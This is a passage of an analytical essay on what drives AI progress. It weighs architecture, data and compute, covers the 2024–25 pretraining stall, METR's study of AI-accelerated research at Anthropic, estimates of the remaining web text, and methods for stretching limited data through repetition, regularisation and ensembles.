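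The measured pace of progress also depends on which architecture is used for comparison. In a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2. A high historical growth rate is therefore not evidence that researchers are still finding better designs.

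The result also makes new designs hard to judge early, because small experiments can miss that a design improves faster with scale. Fu and colleagues' JEPA has 17 million parameters, within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, where the transformer's eventual advantage had mostly not yet appeared. We therefore can't learn much from small JEPAs about how large ones would perform. But supporters of any failed architecture could make the same argument, and only an expensive training run can show whether they are right.

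### Better designs or better text

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include better data as well as better methods. Ho and colleagues could not separate the two, because a model that learns more from each token may have a better design or may have been trained on better text.

A 2026 review by Epoch AI, whose author also worked on Ho and colleagues' study, concludes that data may account for most of the progress. The review covers estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 300 each year. Its best guess is a factor of about 10, including training after pretraining, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Both models are transformers, and the differences in their design don't look large enough to explain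 a gain of that size.

The review credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for data as a source of progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Training a small model on a larger one's outputs can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Figures like this overstate the savings because they leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI also points out that some studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still found very fast progress.

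The review takes seriously the idea that gains grow with scale, but cautions that it rests on a long extrapolation. The idea also fails to explain the year before the review, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than a design whose benefits depend on scale.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) took a representative public model recipe (the architecture and training procedure) and a representative public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was worth a factor of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was worth a factor of 3.7.

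Changing both together gave a gain of about 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44 times. As in the ablations, combining gains measured separately overstates their joint effect.

The study starts with GPT-2, which came after the transformer, so it doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues. Together, the two suggest that there was one large architectural gain before 2019, after which public text improved more than public designs. The result for text may not apply to the largest models. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters most for small networks, which have little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large network can learn almost anything useful.

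They also warn against treating recipe changes as unimportant. Much of the work on model design has gone into making large training runs possible, by preventing numerical failures, saving memory and spreading work over many chips. If the old recipe breaks down at a certain size, extra compute cannot make it match the new one, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

Since May 2024, volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun have competed to train a network the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The best time fell from 45 minutes at the start to under three minutes by early 2025.

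That is a 15-fold improvement in under a year, without better text. One of the most important changes was Muon, a new rule for adjusting the parameters, which the Chinese company Moonshot later adapted for a model with a trillion parameters. Others were newer position encodings, extra connections between distant layers, lower-precision arithmetic and a form of attention that skips most of the distant text. Switching to that form of attention, at the twelfth record, brought one of the largest single improvements. Later records have come from smaller refinements.

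Some of these changes are architectural, but none replaced the transformer. The speedrun also measures time, so faster code helps even when the number of operations stays the same, and its contestants tune everything for one small network. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a handful of ablations captures all the progress, because many small changes that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test can add up.

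### What has changed since 2024

The leading designs have changed in two main ways, and Microsoft's recent model includes both changes. Many now use mixture of experts, the alternative blocks described earlier. Many also use hybrid attention, in which only some layers process all the earlier text, while the rest process part of it or a compressed summary.

Mixture of experts lets a network have many more parameters for the same compute, almost 30 times as many in Microsoft's case. The saving in training compute is far smaller, a factor of about 2 at most according to Gundlach and colleagues, who reviewed the published comparisons and found that the one study with larger gains had not held compute equal. Parameters used for only some tokens evidently help much less than parameters used for every token. Newer methods for choosing the number of experts might make the gain grow with scale, but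 the review only covers designs up to 2023.

Hybrid attention saves more computation on longer texts. In a text of 100,000 tokens, an ordinary attention layer compares each token with an average of 50,000 earlier ones. In Microsoft's arrangement, five of every six layers compare it with at most 512, which reduces the average across all layers to about 8,800, a factor of 5.7. In a network that passes 8,192 numbers per token between layers, attention makes up about half of all operations at that length, so the total number of operations falls by a factor of about 1.7. In a text of 2,000 tokens, attention adds only about 2% to the number of operations, so the hybrid design saves very little. This comparison covers only operations and assumes that the hybrid model predicts just as well.

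Hybrid attention therefore does little to lower the loss in ordinary pretraining. It helps when a model has to read a large body of code or reason at length, which comparisons of training efficiency on short texts don't measure. Patel and Han note that such comparisons also leave out the benefit of designs that save memory while a model is answering users.

A larger gain came from a change in training. Developers trained the first reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's review estimates that this improved performance on difficult science and mathematics questions as much as a roughly tenfold increase in compute would have. That gain is about five times the estimated gain from mixture of experts. The models were still transformers, and they cost much more to run.

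## What more computing power has bought

People who see compute as the limit can accept that reasoning models helped as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have. But they argue that over decades, the winning methods are the ones that improve with more computing power, and that new ideas matter mainly as ways of using it.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the best-known statement of this view. Sutton saw the same pattern in one field after another over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, but progress later levelled off. The breakthrough came from people who relied instead on search and learning, two general methods that improve as computers get faster.

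His first example was chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how strong players think. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with learning added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods trained on recordings replaced systems built on hand-written knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

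Sutton's explanation was the falling price of computing. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way to improve a program. But far more computing power becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. The lesson is therefore compatible with new architectures, as long as they make good use of extra compute. The transformer is one example, since its advantage over the LSTM appears to grow with scale.

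Advocates of larger language models often cite Sutton's essay, but he doesn't share their conclusion and is less sure that these models fit its argument. He told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models use huge amounts of computation but are also a way of putting human knowledge into a machine through text.

Leaders of AI laboratories make more specific claims about how ability grows with computing power. Amodei calls his version the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In his 2026 interview with Patel, he extended it to reinforcement learning, saying that scores on many kinds of task rise steadily with the logarithm of training time. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that rule, each equal gain in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the one before.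 Altman thought the gains were worth the money because their economic value grows even faster than their cost. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI development as building a large computer, pretraining a model on it, and then drawing out abilities the model already has.

These men run companies that raise money to buy chips, so outside measurements are more useful than their opinions. Epoch AI compared the training compute of many models with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, scores would rise by about 8 points a year. Compute doesn't explain all of the improvement, however, because the models trained with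 the most compute are usually also newer, with better text and training methods.

Even people who believe in scale don't think buying chips is enough. Ted Moskovitz leads a team at Anthropic called Science of Scaling, whose job is to work out "how to turn compute into smarter models", as he put it in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. Much of that work is reducing uncertainty before the company commits compute to a large run.

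### The stall of 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is a 25-fold increase in the 28 months between their releases, or about fourfold a year, slightly below the long-run trend of fivefold. During the same period, many observers came to believe that larger training runs had stopped bringing worthwhile improvements.

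The doubts began in November 2024, when news outlets reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released this model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged developers $75 per million tokens of input, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, its standard model at the time. OpenAI's own launch figures made the price hard to justify:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
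|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.5 was much better than GPT-4o, and its 18-point gain on GPQA Diamond was larger than Epoch AI's trend predicts for a tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4.5 looked disappointing because o3-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model, did even better. The comparison shows that in early 2025 a laboratory could get the same improvement in mathematics or science for far less money by training a model to reason, but it is weak evidence about whether pretraining had stopped working.

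This gave OpenAI a second reason, besides the competing demands on its chips, to spend less pretraining compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the reduction to be temporary. Companies kept building data centres while their training runs stayed about the same size, so the computing power available for a larger run grew. But Epoch AI saw possible obstacles, including shortages of good pretraining text and of tasks for reinforcement learning. It also pointed out that training compute is becoming hard to define, now that large models can generate training text for smaller ones.

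### OpenAI's loss record

The losses that OpenAI published for 13 models in November 2026 are the best public evidence on what happened to pretraining during and after the stall. The loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, then hardly changed through GPT-5.2. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026 and kept falling through GPT-6.2 Astra to an unreleased internal model. The company's mathematical results came when the loss was about 0.76, and it expects further new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

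GPT-4.5 is an exception to the plateau. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes that it scored about as well as GPT-5.5, a model released in 2026, and attributes this to its size. The larger training run had therefore lowered the loss, as the scaling formula predicts, even though customers were unimpressed. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), a commentary by a machine learning researcher, concludes from the record as a whole that pretraining has not reached its limit.

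METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the change of pace in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) by fitting two connected straight lines to the losses of the released models. On these lines, the loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the later rate lower the loss by 0.12, more than four years at the earlier rate would.

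The factor of seven depends on the period chosen for comparison. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other. The first line averages that drop with the long plateau that followed. The pace of 2026 is about twice the pace from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

### What a scaling law would have predicted

Scaling laws predict that each tenfold increase in compute will lower the loss by less than the one before. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) notes that this pattern appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes.

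The compute formula from earlier, L = E + K/C^γ with γ about 0.18, gives rough numbers for this. If compute grows fivefold a year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks to 75% of its previous value each year. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 is 0.31 above it. The formula then gives a loss of 0.83 after one year, 0.77 after two and 0.73 after three. The yearly reductions are 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04, whereas OpenAI's record shows almost no reduction for nearly three years and then a steep one.

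The loss reached in 2026 is less surprising than how suddenly it fell. Steady fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by about 370 between March 2023 and November 2026. If the floor is anywhere below 0.68, the formula then predicts a loss under 0.76 by the end of that period. OpenAI expects to reach 0.68, so it evidently believes the floor is lower than that. By this reckoning, the 2026 models only reached the level that steady scaling would have produced. The exponent comes from models trained mostly on web text and may not suit code, and the calculation allows for no improvement in methods. Even so, it shows that a sudden fall in loss need not mean that something new has started to drive progress.

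Pachocki similarly attributes the 2026 fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to AI systems doing research, though he adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He also thinks AI could bring a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed version of the catching-up account. According to gw, it is common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026, known internally as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's chart bends at about that time. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which is longer than the three or four months that outsiders estimate the largest training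 runs take. In gw's view, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then trained successively larger models on computing power it had already accumulated. The commenter presents this as the explanation that alternatives must improve on, but admits that it may be wrong.

If gw is right, the stall was one company's engineering failure and is weak evidence about the value of compute in general. The steep fall would also be partly a one-off, because OpenAI can use up a backlog of ideas and idle chips only once.

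### Doubts about the measurements

The plateau may also be less flat than it looks. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and increased its vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as GPT-4 spreads the same total error over fewer tokens, so its loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96. If OpenAI did not correct for this, a flat line on the chart would hide improvement, a concern Mowshowitz reports. The switch came well before 2026, so it can't explain the steep fall, but it could exaggerate the contrast between the two periods.

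Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggests that laboratories with different tokenizers should report the error per byte of text instead of per token. The total error and the number of bytes stay the same no matter how the developer splits the text into tokens.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out test set is small. The test also consists entirely of the company's own code. OpenAI concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the text they trained on. A similar problem could affect newer models, because if a company adds more code to its training text, its models will improve faster on this test than on ordinary prose.

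Pretraining losses from a second laboratory, Anthropic, also fall over time, which makes it less likely that the trend depends on one dataset. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published them on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

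### METR's study of Anthropic

Researchers need a broader measure than loss to track progress in finished models. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data so that it could attempt such a measurement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

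The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October 2026.

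METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute had been growing all along and contributed to progress both before and after October 2025, but according to METR, its contribution did not suddenly increase.

An example with invented shares makes the difference clearer. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), another set of comments on LessWrong, reports that the index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 15. Suppose growing compute supplied half of the earlier 15 points and still supplies the same amount. The contribution from everything else would then have almost tripled, from 7.5 points a year to 21.5. Compute would still account for about a quarter of all progress, but none of the acceleration.

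METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It called this judgement highly uncertain and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. In an informal poll, staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company.

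The 1.9 figure also depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced it to 1.4, as Bot Mutiny reports. METR's own overall range was 1.3 to 3. The index favours tasks with easily checked answers, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A slow baseline would make a return to the normal pace look like an acceleration, the same problem as with OpenAI's losses.

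Outsiders can check little of this. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but readers still have to take METR's statement about training compute largely on trust.

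The public scores can be interpreted in other ways. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running comment thread begun that year, replied to METR by looking at each company's scores separately. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025. If coding agents had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the leading models should be improving at about four times the original rate, and they aren't. Anthropic may therefore have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. This fits METR's remark that causes other than AI assistance mattered in late 2025, though it doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI since then.

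In dprkay's reading, the scores jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. If so, part of the speed-up came from a single increase in size. METR showed that a jump alone doesn't fit the scores, because they kept rising quickly afterwards.

### Research compute

METR's finding about training compute leaves out research compute, which can be larger. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that most of it went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models.

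The computing power available for experiments is a separate limit, because developers can't tell from theory which changes will work and discard most of the ideas they test. A laboratory with many ideas but few chips has to test them one after another. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and it lists difficulty in running experiments among the disadvantages of having less compute.

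The economist Karthik Tadepalli replied to METR's study that research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. A formula of the kind that economists use for research shows what such an explanation requires:

rate of progress = k × L^(1−θ) × R^θ / H

L is research labour, meaning the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, including any help from AI. R is research compute. H is the difficulty of further progress, which rises as researchers use up the easier ideas, and k is a constant. The exponent θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much research depends on compute rather than labour.

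While progress was steady, labour and compute grew just fast enough to make up for rising difficulty. For progress to become 1.9 times as fast, the combined input, L^(1−θ) × R^θ, must be 1.9 times what it would have been on the old trend. If θ is 0.5, labour and compute, each measured as a multiple of its own trend, must have a product of 1.9², or about 3.6. Research compute at 3.6 times its trend would therefore explain the whole acceleration without help from AI. Researchers who are 3.6 times as productive would also explain it, with compute on trend.

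METR's guess implies that both AI and research compute contributed to the acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale and research compute for the rest, labour is 2.8 times its trend and research compute is 1.3 times its trend. Reversing the shares would swap the two numbers. Both mixtures produce the same benchmark scores, so distinguishing between them requires knowing how fast Anthropic's research compute grew before and after October 2025. The company has not published those figures.

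The answer also depends heavily on θ. If θ is 0.8, raising research compute to only 2.2 times its trend would be enough, but with compute on trend, AI would have to make researchers 25 times as productive. Even the 12-fold gain that some employees reported would then speed up progress by only 1.6 times. The formula may also overstate how much labour contributes, because it assumes that more thinking can always replace some experiments. If some questions can be settled only by training a model, even researchers with excellent AI assistants will have to wait for chips.

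The division between the two inputs is partly artificial, however. AI agents run on chips, so a laboratory that uses more agents also needs more compute to run them. Agents may also find ways to run the same experiment with fewer operations, which has the same effect as buying more research compute. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments would significantly hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived.

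### How long compute can keep growing

Rising revenue and investment have let the leading laboratories use a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out that they still use only part of the supply. Within a few years, however, growth in their computing power may depend on how fast chip production grows. Spending on AI data centres and equipment is approaching $1 trillion a year, and speeding up production much further would require dramatic changes in the economy.

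A laboratory that obtains ten times the compute will also need about 3.2 times as much training text if it follows Hoffmann's rule.

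## How much text is left and how far it can be stretched

People who see data as the limit doubt that this much text will exist. In a December 2024 talk, Ilya Sutskever declared "peak data" and compared data to fossil fuel. He argued that pretraining as the field had known it would end because there is only one internet.

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall again more than a year after Sutskever's talk, which is evidence against the most literal reading of what he said. But a lower loss doesn't show how much of the gain came from new text, larger networks or better use of old text, so he may still be right about the supply of text.

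### New data or new ideas

The AI researcher Jack Morris goes further in a 2025 essay, republished by Freethink as *There are no new ideas in AI*. He counts four breakthroughs behind today's models and matches each to a source of data that nobody had used at scale before. Deep neural networks took off in 2012 with ImageNet, a large database of labelled images. The transformer let developers train on the text of the internet. InstructGPT, in 2022, drew on people's judgements of which answers were good. Reasoning models, from 2024, learn from programs such as compilers and calculators that can check an answer. Morris says the methods were much older. He traces the way models learn to predict text to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the type of reinforcement learning developers now use to 1992.

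Morris also cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a rival design, the state-space model, until it did about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. He infers that a given dataset limits how much any model can learn from it. A match between two designs doesn't establish such a limit, because a third might do better, and Gundlach and colleagues found a large difference between the transformer and the LSTM. Morris's list is more convincing as an account of past progress. Patel and Han's experiments, in which newer text helped more than newer recipes, support that account for the years since 2019.

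However, the list uses the word "data" loosely. A compiler contains no text to learn from and can only check what a model writes, so most of the training material comes from the model's own attempts. Whether reasoning models are evidence for a data limit or for a way around it depends on whether those attempts count as data.

### The stock of public text

The standard estimate of how much text is on the indexed web comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Epoch AI. It multiplies about 250 billion web pages in Google's index by 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, then divides by four bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, the study gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

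Much of this text is too low in quality to be worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues estimated from two studies of filtering that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without making their models noticeably worse. They multiplied this usable portion by three to five because developers can train on the same text several times. The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

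About 10–40% of the 510 trillion tokens, or roughly 50 to 200 trillion, is distinct and usable, so the often-quoted 300 trillion is not a count of distinct text. Moonshot trained *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Microsoft AI trained its recent model on 33.55 trillion. Microsoft's total equals between a sixth and two-thirds of the distinct, usable text, although it includes books and may include repeats.

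Villalobos and colleagues found that the largest training datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year, and they expected the indexed web to grow by at most 10% a year. If these trends continued, a single training run would use the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. The first version of their paper, in 2022, had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. Researchers then found that well-filtered web pages can produce better models than curated collections, which enlarged the usable stock. Epoch AI was still giving the 2024 figures in May 2026.

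Companies also hold text that the public can't see. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, which could bring the total to three quadrillion. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so quickly. It would also seriously violate users' privacy, and the text is split among rival companies. Paying people to write doesn't look practical either. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

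Morris suggests video as the next source of data. YouTube users upload about 500 hours of it every minute, which he considers far more material than all the text on the internet. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of video at the equivalent of 1,350 trillion tokens and images at 300 trillion, and concluded that neither is large enough to prevent a shortage. But the video estimate depends partly on how many tokens researchers choose to count per hour, and a model may learn things from video that it can't learn from any amount of text.

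### The compute at which text runs short

When the text runs out depends on how many tokens developers use for each parameter. A model trained on D tokens, with k tokens per parameter, has D/k parameters. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it takes 6D²/k operations. The table applies this formula to the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, as if none of them were repeated.

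| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (Hoffmann's rule) | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 100 | 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 960 (Microsoft AI's recent model) | 310 billion | 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under Hoffmann's rule, exhausting the stock of text would take 54 times as much compute. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, they would reach that level around the start of 2028, in line with the estimate by Villalobos and colleagues. Companies rarely disclose the compute behind their best models, so some 2026 runs may have used much more than Grok 4's.

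At Microsoft's ratio, which counts only the parameters that the network uses for each token, a run barely larger than Grok 4's would need all 300 trillion tokens. A company that is short of text can still train a larger network on fewer tokens per parameter, but the finished model will cost more to run. Developers therefore need so much text partly because they want models that are cheap to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using five times Hoffmann's ratio would bring the shortage forward by about a year.

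### Repeating the text

Training on the same text more than once is the simplest way to stretch it. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), found that up to about four passes through a dataset were almost as good as the same amount of fresh text, and further passes helped less and less. By their estimate, repetition can make a dataset as useful as one at most 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues capped this multiplier at five in their own estimate, because getting close to 15 would take an impractical number of passes.

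Muennighoff's formula has the same ceiling for networks of every size. Qin and colleagues checked this with 356 training runs on networks of 14 million to 600 million parameters, some of which went through their text 64 times. They replaced the data term of the scaling formula with

B/(D + η·D′)^β

where D is the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of derived tokens, meaning repeated or rewritten ones. The factor η is the value of a derived token compared with a fresh one. At 1 it is just as good, and at 0 it is worthless. For every run, the researchers worked out which η would make the formula match the loss they had measured. They then fitted a curve to the results:

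η = (R\*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R\*))

R\* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

Here r is D′/D, which for repetition is the number of extra passes, and K, ρ and σ are constants. R\* is the most that the extra data can add, as a multiple of D. If R\* is 2, training on a trillion tokens can never be more effective than training on three trillion distinct tokens, however many times the trillion are repeated.

For repetition, ρ is −0.42 and σ is −0.41, so the ceiling falls as a network gets more fresh text per parameter and as it gets larger. The next table shows what these constants imply at 20 tokens per parameter. Qin and colleagues' experiments cover the sizes in the first two rows, and the other two rows are extrapolations.

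| Parameters | Value of a second pass, compared with fresh text | Ceiling on all repeats, as a multiple of the original text |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 96% | 13.6 |
| 600 million | 88% | 4.0 |
| 3 billion | 79% | 2.1 |
| 70 billion | 47% | 0.6 |

For a network with Chinchilla's size and amount of text, a second pass would help about half as much as new text, and later passes would add almost nothing. Unlimited repetition would lower its loss by about 0.015, compared with 0.055 for ten times as much new text under the same constants. A plausible reason is that a large network learns more from a passage the first time than a small one does, and so gains less from seeing it again.

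The estimate of a 300 trillion token stock assumes that repetition multiplies the usable text by three to five. If the ceiling for the largest networks is below 1, the effective stock is close to the 50 to 200 trillion tokens of distinct text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times Grok 4's compute, would use 100 trillion tokens. If compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach that size in the second half of 2026.

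The extrapolation is too long to give a reliable date. Keeping the 600-million-parameter result fixed and varying σ over its 95% interval gives a ceiling anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 for a 70-billion-parameter network. When Qin and colleagues fitted the formula to only their two smallest sizes, its predictions for the larger networks' losses were off by about 8%. For a loss near 2, that is an error of 0.16, roughly ten times the benefit of unlimited repetition in the Chinchilla example.

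The evidence that the ceiling varies is better, because a version of the formula with a constant ceiling had a prediction error about 40% larger. On the other side, Qin and colleagues cite a proof by Tingkai Yan and colleagues that in linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, larger datasets can stand more repetition.

### Regularisation, ensembles and distillation

Under the usual training recipe, repeating text eventually makes the network overfit, meaning that it memorises details of its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff's formula can't show this because it predicts that loss falls with every pass, and the fit excluded most of the runs that overfitted. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how much a developer with unlimited compute could get out of a fixed text, in their case only 200 million tokens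 of web pages. With ordinary settings, too many passes made the loss rise, and a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Kim and colleagues' first remedy was stronger regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage memorising. They used weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so that only patterns that recur in the text have a lasting effect. Developers usually set its strength at 0.1. The best value was 0.8 for a network with 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for the two largest. Larger networks now always did better, and from the trend the researchers estimated that an infinitely large network would reach a loss of 3.43. The larger networks also did best with eight passes through the text and the smaller ones with 16, which fits Qin and colleagues' finding that large networks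 gain less from reuse.

Kim and colleagues got a still lower loss by averaging the predictions of several networks, known as an ensemble. They trained each network on the same text, but with different random starting numbers and a different order of documents. Three networks of 300 million parameters each were enough to beat 3.43, the lowest loss a single network could reach at any size. With unlimited networks, the estimated loss was 3.34, or 3.27 after they retuned the training for ensembles. They explain this with earlier theory, which holds that when several features of a text would each be enough to make a prediction, one network tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained networks learn different ones.

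Combining large networks with large ensembles gave the lowest loss. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it, even with unlimited compute. The usual recipe in this comparison already repeated its text as often as was useful, so the saving is in addition to the gain from repetition.

In the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, multiplying the text by 5.17 cuts the data term to 55% of its former value. This is a large gain for methods that need no new text, and it contradicts Morris's idea that no training trick can get around the limit set by a dataset. But with datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, a 5.17-fold saving delays the shortage by just under two years.

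It also takes a great deal of computing power. Training eight networks for 16 passes each takes 128 times the compute of training one network of the same size for a single pass. A laboratory that already puts all the chips it can spare into one training run can't do this, so the method becomes attractive only once computing power has far outgrown the supply of text. Running the finished ensemble is less of a problem, because a small network can be trained to imitate its predictions, a technique called distillation. Kim and colleagues used it to compress eight networks into one and kept 83% of the benefit.

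The main doubt is whether the saving will hold at larger scales. Microsoft's model trained on more than 160,000 times as much text as these experiments used. Kim and colleagues repeated their measurements with more tokens and predict that the saving will persist, but this too is an extrapolation. In a test closer to what companies do, they trained an existing model further on mathematical text, and an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat the standard method with 73 billion. Even if the general saving shrinks at scale, methods like this could be useful in narrow subjects where good text is already scarce.

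### Rewriting the text

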